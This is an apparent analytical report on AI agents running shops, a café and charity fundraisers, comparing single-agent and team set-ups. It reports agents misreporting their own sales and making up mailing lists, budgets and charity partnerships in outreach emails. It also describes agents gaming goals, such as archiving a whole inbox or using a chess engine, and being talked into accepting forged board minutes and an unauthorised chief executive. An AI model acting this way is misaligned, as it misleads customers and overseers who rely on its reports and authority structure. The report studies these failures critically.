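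The weekly figures combine all the locations, so a good week in London can hide a bad one in New York. People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. But the change from frequent losses to steady profits is large, and Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at finding products and pricing them above cost.

### Seymour Cash

Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that he and his colleagues added a manager, Cash, because Claudius gave things away when people asked. They prompted Cash to put profit first at all times. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75, banned profit margins below 50 per cent and set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000. The message listed revenue to date as $2,649.20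 but understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost more than a discount, so the fall in discounts doesn't show that the shop gave away less money overall. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 in a month gives away $700. With 80 per cent fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which would still cost $700.

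Claudius also asked Cash to approve lenient treatment of particular customers. Cash refused more than 100 of these requests and approved about eight times as many. Some of the approved requests may have been reasonable, such as a refund for an order that never came. But Backlund's description suggests that Cash also became less strict. Cash began as a tough manager, but when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two held much the same view.

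Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each let through 30 per cent of bad requests, 9 per cent get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 30 per cent when they always make the same errors.

One such shared error began when a product engineer asked to lock in a price now for a large onion purchase in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the price rose, and the customer would pay it if the price fell. At 80 cents the shop would have owed $60, and the terms included no fee for taking that risk. Neither agent took into account that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States, and Cash cancelled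 the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

Claudius even became confused about who its manager was. While it was holding a vote on the new agent's name, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The suggestion then became "Big Mihir", after a member of staff, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore the post to Cash. In the newsroom trial, Cash accepted forged board minutes that suspended its own power to approve decisions, according to the article reprinted by To Vima.

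### What the agents wrote to each other

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "eternal transcendence" and summed up almost 13 hours of work as $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this perfect and added a list of achievements, including the 27 notes it had written about the journey. When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by similarity of meaning, one cluster was about religion, existence and transcendence.

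This was a form of looping that involved two agents. No customer or supplier was sending them anything new, so each reply built on the last one and usually agreed with it. Petersson guesses that the models are still helpful assistants whatever their prompts say, and that this shows as their own conversation fills the context window. Anthropic had seen a similar drift towards spiritual language in its Claude 4 models before their release. It eventually stopped the overnight conversations with more forceful prompts.

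Andon Labs had described a more harmful version in August 2025. Its agents' language became more extreme over time as they read their own and each other's messages, and in the worst cases they treated the situation as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. In one incident, customers asked for refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who handled refunds by hand did not respond for more than half an hour. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with capitalized text about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. The sensible response would have been to tell the customers that refunds would be late and keep selling.

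That agent was mostly escalating by itself, so escalation doesn't require a team. But Andon Labs found that agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month at "zero risk". Its manager replied that this would transform their empire, when it should have asked how the agent arrived at the $500 estimate.

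In one deployment, two operations agents worked under a chief executive agent for months, and Andon Labs saw neither try to overrule or sidestep its decisions. This is mildly reassuring about power struggles between agents, although agents have little reason to rebel against a manager that usually gives way. Some orders did go unfollowed later, apparently because of bad timing. Backlund described a case in which Cash told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Cash complained that this was the third time.

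### Which changes helped

| Change | Anthropic's view | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Contributed to the improvement | Better tools and prompts came with them |
| Records and research tools | Helped a lot | Newer models may use tools better |
| Required procedures | Among the most effective changes | They depended on the research tools |
| Manager | Little help, perhaps a hindrance | Discounts also fell because of better prompts and less pressure from customers |
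| Merchandise agent | More successful than the manager, partly because its role was separate | Branded goods were in demand, and Andon Labs bought the etching machine |

Anthropic based these views on watching the shop, and it never tested one change at a time. It altered the set-up throughout, with no clear division between the two phases. Testing every combination of just four changes (model, tools, procedures and manager) would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of the shop, each run several times.

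By late August 2025, Andon Labs had run a team with a chief executive for months, and none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. Adding a manager to Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore not enough to make the business profitable. Cash may still have helped once the other improvements were in place, or the shop might have done better without it.

A simulation could separate the effects of managers from those of better tools, but the standard one, Vending-Bench 2, can't. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a survey of what agent tests measure, notes that it has no colleagues, managers or approvals.

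The case for procedures is stronger because it is easy to see how they help. In the first phase, Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, and the new procedure made it check. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic called this a rediscovery of bureaucracy, in which checklists act as a kind of institutional memory. The procedure made the shop more coherent, but the foresight came from the people who wrote the procedure.

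Better models may need less of this help. In the June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that Cash and Claudius worked together better on the latest Sonnet model. Cash ran new projects, such as a mystery box for sale, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed a manager less to check them. Backlund added that Andon Labs had not explored different arrangements of agents enough to know which works best.

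### Single agents against teams

Controlled experiments have compared single agents with teams on shorter tasks. The largest, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the gap varied greatly from task to task.

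On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used its budget on messages about them.

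Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Coordinators did limit the damage from mistakes. In an estimate based on the run logs, teams that worked without communicating multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. But this estimate measures extra work caused by poor coordination. When failed tasks are counted instead, the teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

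Running a shop involves both kinds of work. Agents can easily divide up the job of comparing twenty wholesalers. But setting prices, ordering stock and keeping enough cash depend on one another, more like the Minecraft tasks, so if different agents handle them, each has to learn promptly what the others have done.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two programming features to build that touched the same code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, around 50 per cent below the rate of one agent that built both features. The agents sent vague or late messages, left direct questions unanswered and broke promises about who would change what. The pairs had no manager, so the result doesn't show whether one would reduce these coordination problems.

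Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such losses. Let *A* be the right answer, *C* everything one agent has read and *M* a message it writes from *C*. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(*A*; *M*) ≤ I(*A*; *C*)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. The message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. With equal amounts of reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams in their experiments too. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read, and teams can catch up when it doesn't.

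Shop agents often struggle to handle many requests at once. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune sent dozens of simultaneous requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before, though the supplies arrived just in time. Splitting Claudius into branches was a sensible response to this kind of overload, regardless of whether its manager helped.

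The experiment closest to a business is *DeliveryBench* (2025), in which agents work as couriers in a simulated city and try to maximise profit over two hours. They choose orders, recharge their scooters and can help teammates. The table gives hourly profit per agent.

| Arrangement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One courier alone in the city | $31.70 | $27.30 | $28.40 |
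| Eight competitors | $14.20 | $20.50 | $21.20 |
| Four pairs | $22.60 | $19.50 | $24.30 |
| Two teams of four | $10.40 | $8.70 | $12.60 |
| One team of eight | $9.60 | $16.50 | $15.10 |

The lone courier had no rivals for orders or charging points, so only the arrangements with eight couriers can be compared fairly. Claude and Gemini earned more in pairs than as competitors, but all three models earned less in larger teams. Couriers asked for help more often as teams grew, and sometimes agreed to help and then forgot.

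Choosing which model to give a task to is also hard. In *DecisionBench* (2026), where agents could hand steps of a long task to other models, perfect choices would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that design their own teams of agents. These generally did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, and cost up to ten times as much. On a set of financial problems, however, a team designed by experts did better than the automatically designed teams and usually better than the single model. Its agents extracted the data and did the calculations, while ordinary program code controlled when each agent worked and compared the final results. The team was coherent because people had worked out the steps in advance, as they had for Claudius's pricing procedure.

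## A shop and a café run by AI managers

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. The office shops had mostly sold snacks from a fridge to people who worked nearby. The new agents had to set up premises on a public street and hire and manage staff. Fortune (2026) describes each business as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and reports that Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, says there are zero human "decision-makers". Both agents did many separate jobs well, but the boutique had made no profit by August, nor had the café by November. People also supplied more of the judgement than Petersson's phrase suggests.

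### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop at 2102 Union Street, in the upscale Cow Hollow district. As Stan describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the company then put an agent called Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. The company told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. The launch announcement, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, left Luna free to "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

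Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It realised it would need people in the shop, so it advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The shop sells art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and food. Its website, which calls Luna the owner, states a belief in "the analog" and offers visitors free coffee. These choices fit together, but one would also expect them from a model that has read many descriptions of boutiques. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says that a shop selling coffee-table games and tote bags would be unremarkable in Cow Hollow if a person ran it. The books, which include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The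 Singularity Is Near*, are more distinctive. They may be a shrewd choice for customers who have come to see an AI's shop, or they may only reflect what a language model associates with itself.

Luna had hired staff but scheduled nobody for the opening. Writing a job advert and interviewing an applicant each have an obvious next step, but a staff schedule has to connect the hiring to the opening date. Within two weeks of the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reported large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly doubted.

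Some readers of the discussion site Hacker News doubted that Luna was in charge and asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made. Luna replied in a blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and gave examples from that week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly as Andon Labs' earlier agents had invented scripts and inspection reports. But even by this account, Luna asked "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties".

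### The Stockholm café

The café opened on 18 April in the Vasastan neighbourhood. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. According to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them.

Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Its hires included Kajetan Grzelczak, who appears behind the counter in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

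AutoGPT could not have come close to doing all this work. But each of these tasks is bounded, and someone at the other end usually corrects mistakes. For example, a permit office can return an incomplete form. Supply orders don't get the same check, because a wholesaler has no reason to question an order for too many gloves.

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. In the first week it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that when the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases.

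The canned tomatoes show more clearly how Mona went wrong. According to Andon Labs, fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Mona solved the spoilage problem but ignored what the tomatoes were for, since few people want canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich. The Associated Press reported that no dish on the menu used the canned tomatoes.

The bread orders probably mattered more than either. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes days when Mona ordered too much bread and others when it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Gloves don't spoil, so if the staff used 20 a day, 3,000 would last five months and the café would have lost very little. When bread is missing, the café loses sales the same day, and the problem comes back every morning.

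Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. A human manager might have learned this norm from colleagues in the first week.

### Sales and losses

Reports on the café's finances seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things at different times. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) and COINTURK FINANCE's *AI-Run Café Faces Mixed Outcomes in Stockholm*, both trade reports from the first weeks, give customer numbers and revenue. The Associated Press reported sales and the remaining budget. The most recent figures are in Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (12 November 2026).

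| Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 50 to 80 customers a day | Qahwa World |
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor in revenue, or a little under $5,000 | COINTURK FINANCE |
| Opening to early May | $5,700 in sales, with less than $5,000 of the budget left | Associated Press, cited by Landymore |
| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | Tuutti |

The early figures are consistent. Sales of $5,700 over about two weeks come to roughly $400 a day, or $5 to $8 for each of the 50 to 80 daily customers, which is about the price of a coffee and a bun. The café was nearly out of money even though it was busy.

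Qahwa World attributes most of the spending to one-time set-up costs, which a human owner would have faced too. Landymore says needless supplies used up more than three quarters of the budget, but that is unlikely because napkins and gloves are cheap.

Set-up costs can't explain the November figures. If each early customer made one purchase, the number of purchases had fallen by at least 80 per cent. Nine purchases at the earlier prices would bring in between $45 and $73, and the café would have to pay for ingredients and a barista out of that. According to Tuutti, on many of these days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

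The boutique's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months, a loss of about $7,800 a month, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Werchota, in notes to a podcast, puts the rent at $7,500 a month. If the shop paid that rent out of its balance, rent accounted for $37,500 of the $38,800 loss, and sales roughly covered wages, stock and the fit-out. If Andon Labs paid the rent separately, Luna did much worse, because sales fell $38,800 short of those costs. Either way, at that rate the remaining money would run out about 13 months into the 36-month lease.

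### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire one of the shop's workers. The company said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person. TIME reported this the same day in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna had written the policy itself, in a staff handbook, six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Writing this sensible rule in advance shows some foresight, although most staff handbooks contain something similar.

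Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only 6 of the worker's 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11, even though on one shift the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Among other problems, the worker bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. For months Luna responded with warnings and extra training, each reasonable for a first offence, but it took no step that affected the worker's contract.

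Someone at Andon Labs prompted the change by asking Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. The same person pointed out that the worker had already had several talks about lateness. According to Nasha Niva, which summarises TIME's report, Lukas Petersson admitted that the question was leading and made the expected answer clear.

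Luna first recommended a formal warning, the next step under its own policy, and later recommended dismissal. It favored breaking the news in a conversation, which meant a human would have to do it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Luna supplied the rule and the final recommendation, but a human noticed that nobody was applying the rule, decided that this mattered and hinted at the remedy. According to Ynetnews, the company says its staff step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. In this case they stepped in when it tolerated a late worker, which is neither illegal nor unethical.

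Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the leading question, they show how models judge a case that someone has laid out for them, but not whether a model would have raised the matter by itself. A better test would restart Luna at the tenth late arrival without asking it anything. Another would have the human ask whether there was some way to keep the worker. If Luna then recommended keeping the worker, it would be agreeing with whoever asked, as Claudius did over discounts.

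Reports also disagree about which model Luna used. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star names the newer Opus 4.8. Luna may have changed models during the experiment, so the model that made the final recommendation may have been stronger than the one that ignored most of the late arrivals.

People who worked for Luna had mixed views. Ynetnews quotes staff who found having an algorithm as a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". A part-time worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't trouble him, since he had found his former colleague unreliable. He was more worried that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

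Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner. He also warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and to follow goals, and that people might not want a future where such models can fire them.

### Why the agents fell short

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames Mona's limited context window for the strange orders. She told the Associated Press that once an order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". The same problem would explain how Luna lost its handbook, and it fits the bread orders fairly well. It would also explain the 3,000 gloves if Mona ordered them in several batches, forgetting the previous batch each time. It doesn't explain a single order of that size, or why Mona bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

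Lost context is also the easiest of these problems to fix. Claudius did better once its stock list always showed what each item had cost, and a similar list of past orders might have stopped Mona from buying the same supplies twice.

Andon Labs also thinks that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at acting without being asked. This second weakness fits the dismissal better than forgetting does. Luna could see without the handbook that a worker who was late for most shifts was a problem, and it had warned the worker. But while a late arrival prompts a manager to message the worker, nothing in an ordinary day prompts the manager to check whether the messages are working. A developer could schedule a monthly staff review, which would probably help, as fixed procedures helped the office shop, but the agent would still be acting on an instruction.

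Lukas Petersson also attributed the boutique's losses to lenient management and a lack of business intuition, and said Luna struggled to make firm decisions about discipline and spending. Leniency about lateness can't have cost the shop much. Andon Market's website lists hours totalling 56 a week, or more than 1,000 since April. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had closed the shop for a full hour, it would have lost less than 2 per cent of its trading time.

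Poor judgement about what to sell, and to whom, is a more plausible cause. A shopkeeper trying to make a profit would notice which candles weren't selling and order something else. The worker's complaint to Pirate Wires suggests that Luna didn't do this enough. In terms of the four marks, both agents invested, since they fitted out premises and bought stock, but there is little sign that they revised their plans as they kept losing money.

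Start-up costs are the most plausible explanation for the café's losses in May and the least plausible for its losses in November. How well they explain the boutique's losses depends on who paid the rent. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first year, and nobody tested a human manager with $100,000 and a lease on the same street. The losses alone therefore don't show that Luna ran the shop worse than a human beginner would have, even though newer models make steady profits in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

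### Publicity

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the boutique has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and concedes that articles like his own help the company. The shop's website displays its coverage in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News above the description of what it sells.

Petersson gives a different reason for opening it. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, he wants the public to think about AI employers now, while humans can still shape what happens. He worries that the document setting out Claude's principles, written by Anthropic, includes nothing about AIs employing humans. Both reasons could be true, because a company needs publicity to start a public debate.

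Andon Labs also published many details that make its agents look foolish, including the eggs and the forgotten handbook. But it chose which episodes to publish, and funny mistakes attract more attention than routine work done well. An owner who gains from that attention has less reason to stop a bad order.

Publicity also affects the sales figures. Qahwa World described the café's early customers as curious visitors, and they could chat with Mona while ordering. People who come once to see an AI manager don't necessarily come back for the coffee, which may be why the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in spring but fewer than 10 purchases by November. To keep sales up, Mona would have had to notice that the first crowd was temporary and give people nearby a reason to return.

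## Fundraising and other open mandates on the public internet

Spectators matter even more in the AI Village than they did at the Stockholm café. The Village is run by AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage Future. Since April 2025, a group of agents there has pursued broad goals on the open internet every weekday, and anyone can watch. Spectators have given the agents money, bought their T-shirts, solved puzzles for them and sent them on pointless errands, so it is often hard to tell how much of a result the agents achieved themselves.

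Binksmith describes the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own Linux computer, an email account and access to a shared group chat. After each click or command, the scaffold returns a screenshot. Every 40 actions, it prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember, then starts a new context window containing those notes. Staff set each goal with a message in the chat, where viewers could also write until the summer of 2025. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and had more than 15 working four hours a day by June 2026.

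### The 2025 charity campaign

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The team started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, but staff replaced all except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models along the way. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

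The agents chose a charity quickly. On the first day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements could save a life for $3,500. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a summary written by a Claude model, says the agents later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who couldn't give to a US-based charity.

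Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that reached donors. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release, answered questions from the public and posted on a forum about effective charity. Its most popular tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations. o1 wrote comments on Reddit to earn the standing it needed to post appeals there later, but Reddit suspended the account as a bot before the plan could work.

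Much of the other work produced no useful result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, because thanks make people more likely to give again. It drafted a message and invented an address to send it to, and a human had to explain why the email wouldn't arrive. Several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient box, and agents repeatedly failed to share files with one another. Even well-made plans and progress trackers didn't bring in donations, and the agents wrote so many of them that staff urged them to do something else.

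Most of the money came early. The agents had raised $257 after a week, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*, and $1,678 by 23 April, according to an agent's memory published by AI Digest. They raised only $306 in the last 16 days, although stronger models had joined by then. This suggests that followers of the project gave once, while they were curious.

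### A party with 23 guests

The agents then chose to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, so the agents added a suggestion from Twitter and set out to celebrate the story with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025, heard the story and voted on what should happen next.

The agents had written the story, made the slides and built the sign-up form, but they had much more trouble finding a venue. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, made up a budget and a phone. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, three agents sent eight emails between them to venues in 26 days, and one led to negotiations over a place that turned out to cost $7,500. Staff eventually told the agents to drop the search and pick a park.

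o3 also referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. When it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the missing contacts, even after several people told them that there had never been any. This is the same kind of derailment as in the vending simulation, but here the mistake spread to the whole team because the agents took one another's statements at face value and saved them in their notes.

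A coincidence that day shows how easily an observer could give the agents too much credit. Claude Opus 4 was trying to order cheese pizza for the guests, and a few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived. They were leftovers from a nearby running group that knew nothing about the agents.

### Four T-shirt shops

From 26 June to 16 July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from online shops selling T-shirts and other merchandise. When the contest ended, a staff member checked the accounts and posted the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

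| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the four agents had the wrong number for their own sales, which an agent pursuing profit should have tracked. Opus misread the order page, and staff suspected that o3 and Gemini had not checked theirs recently. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another summary by a Claude model, repeats these mistakes, reporting that o3 sold nothing and that Gemini never listed a product.

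Gemini spent much of the contest struggling with what it thought was a broken computer, though it was mostly misclicking, and published a plea for help from a "trapped" AI. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the human editors correct the agent's account of these supposed faults and note that staff had answered an earlier request for help, but Gemini had ignored the reply. In a debating contest that September, the agents kept stopping to document bugs, 48 per cent of which they could not reproduce, according to a summary on AI Digest's timeline.

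Viewers made things worse by posting invented market news in the chat, including a report of a government subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini gave up its planned design and drew a bear. Staff then closed the chat to see what the agents would do without advice.

Opus won after publishing more than 25 promotional articles on a free website. Some advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5 per cent, but o3 tested the checkout and published an article saying the discount did not exist. Nobody measured whether the articles helped sales, and many of the customers already followed the Village. One of them had to buy a shirt in extra small because the agents had listed most of their shirts in a single size.

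### Invented partnerships and newer models

In the autumn of 2025, the agents built a website that helps people find benefits they qualify for, as part of a goal to reduce global poverty. They then built a daily puzzle game. To promote both, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only dozens arrived because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that most of the messages contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities or wide use of the game. For another goal, the agents recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment before discovering that they had never built the conditions they meant to compare.

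Earlier office agents had invented documents mainly to satisfy a persistent customer. The Claude agents' claims were more useful to the assigned goal, since a charity might well take more interest in a website that others already use, but this doesn't prove that the agents intended to deceive. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. The count excludes false claims that agents made without first stating that they would. o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated it as real. The Village's memory makes this easy, since an agent's notes may keep the numbers but omit the word "placeholder".

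In two other episodes, agents appear to have chosen their methods more deliberately. In a chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. When asked to empty its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every message at once. Both methods achieved the stated result, but not what the staff had in mind.

Tekofsky found that newer models worked faster and stayed on task longer. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in the chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. GPT-5.2 did not make up budgets or phones, as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro carried on after setbacks that would have led its predecessor to despair. The newer models still often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

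The scaffold probably explains little of the remaining weakness. Binksmith reports that a second copy of Opus 4.5 ran for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that staff noticed no major difference. But the Village usually has only one copy of each model, with months of its own notes. A model that expects bugs may have learned to do so from its notes, and a fresh copy might behave differently.

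### The fundraiser repeated

In April 2026, AI Digest again gave agents the goal of raising money for charity, with about the same number of hours as in 2025. The new agents were far more capable than the 2025 team but raised only $510, as Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
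| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Main Twitter following | Hundreds | About 10 |

They finished more than the first team had, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. They were also more careful about the total. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, a post by the agents, directed readers to live data from the donation platforms so that they could check it. (The same post called the campaign the agents' first major project, a year after the Village's first fundraiser.)

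However, the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had just spent a week meeting agents outside the Village, and they carried on the same way when the goal changed. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An agent sensitive to its goal would have considered whether its readers had money to give.

The rules also made talking to other agents the easiest form of promotion. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) mentions a strict ban on unsolicited outreach to humans. Staff had introduced restrictions after the false emails of 2025, and by June 2026 agents needed approval to contact people but not to contact other AIs. GPT-5.4 did something even easier than talking to agents and repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what the others were doing.

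Some old habits also persisted in later models. That summer, the agents competed to be the best assistant to a series of invented clients, and they produced "sprawling documentation empires", according to a Claude-written summary on AI Digest's site.

### What the audience contributed

Tekofsky thinks donations fell mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. People watching the agents had been the main donors in 2025. A year later they could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty.

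The totals are small enough that this could be the whole explanation. The post by gemini-3-1-pro reports $320 from 12 donors, or about $27 each. If gifts averaged that much in both years, about 74 people gave in 2025 and about 19 in 2026. One popular post, whoever wrote it, could bring in the 55 donors that make up the difference.

The two campaigns therefore say little about which team was better at fundraising. To measure the agents' contribution, one would have to compare

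raised by the agents − raised by a plain donation page with the same publicity

If a page announcing "the first AI fundraiser" would have collected $1,500 in 2025 with no further work, the agents' month of effort added $484. If the page would have collected only $200, they added almost $1,800. Nobody ran such a page for comparison, and it is too late to run one now because a new AI fundraiser would not be the first.

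Credit for the party is harder to divide because the event needed both agents and people. Larissa Schiavo might never have volunteered to lead it without Sonnet's tweet asking for a host, and there might have been nowhere to hold it without the staff's instruction to pick a park. If each contribution gets credit for everything that depended on it, the shares add up to more than the whole. It is more informative to ask who made each decision. The agents decided what the story was about, which park to use and how to advertise, while people decided that the search for a venue had gone on long enough. As with Luna's late employee, a human noticed that the current approach wasn't working.

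Spectators also held the agents back by getting them to play Wordle, watch cat videos and tutor someone's child in mathematics. Some helped by telling the agents that they had no budget and getting them past tests designed to keep bots out. Closing the chat removed both the help and the distraction, so it made the agents' behaviour easier to interpret but did not show which had mattered more.

### An attack on a maintainer

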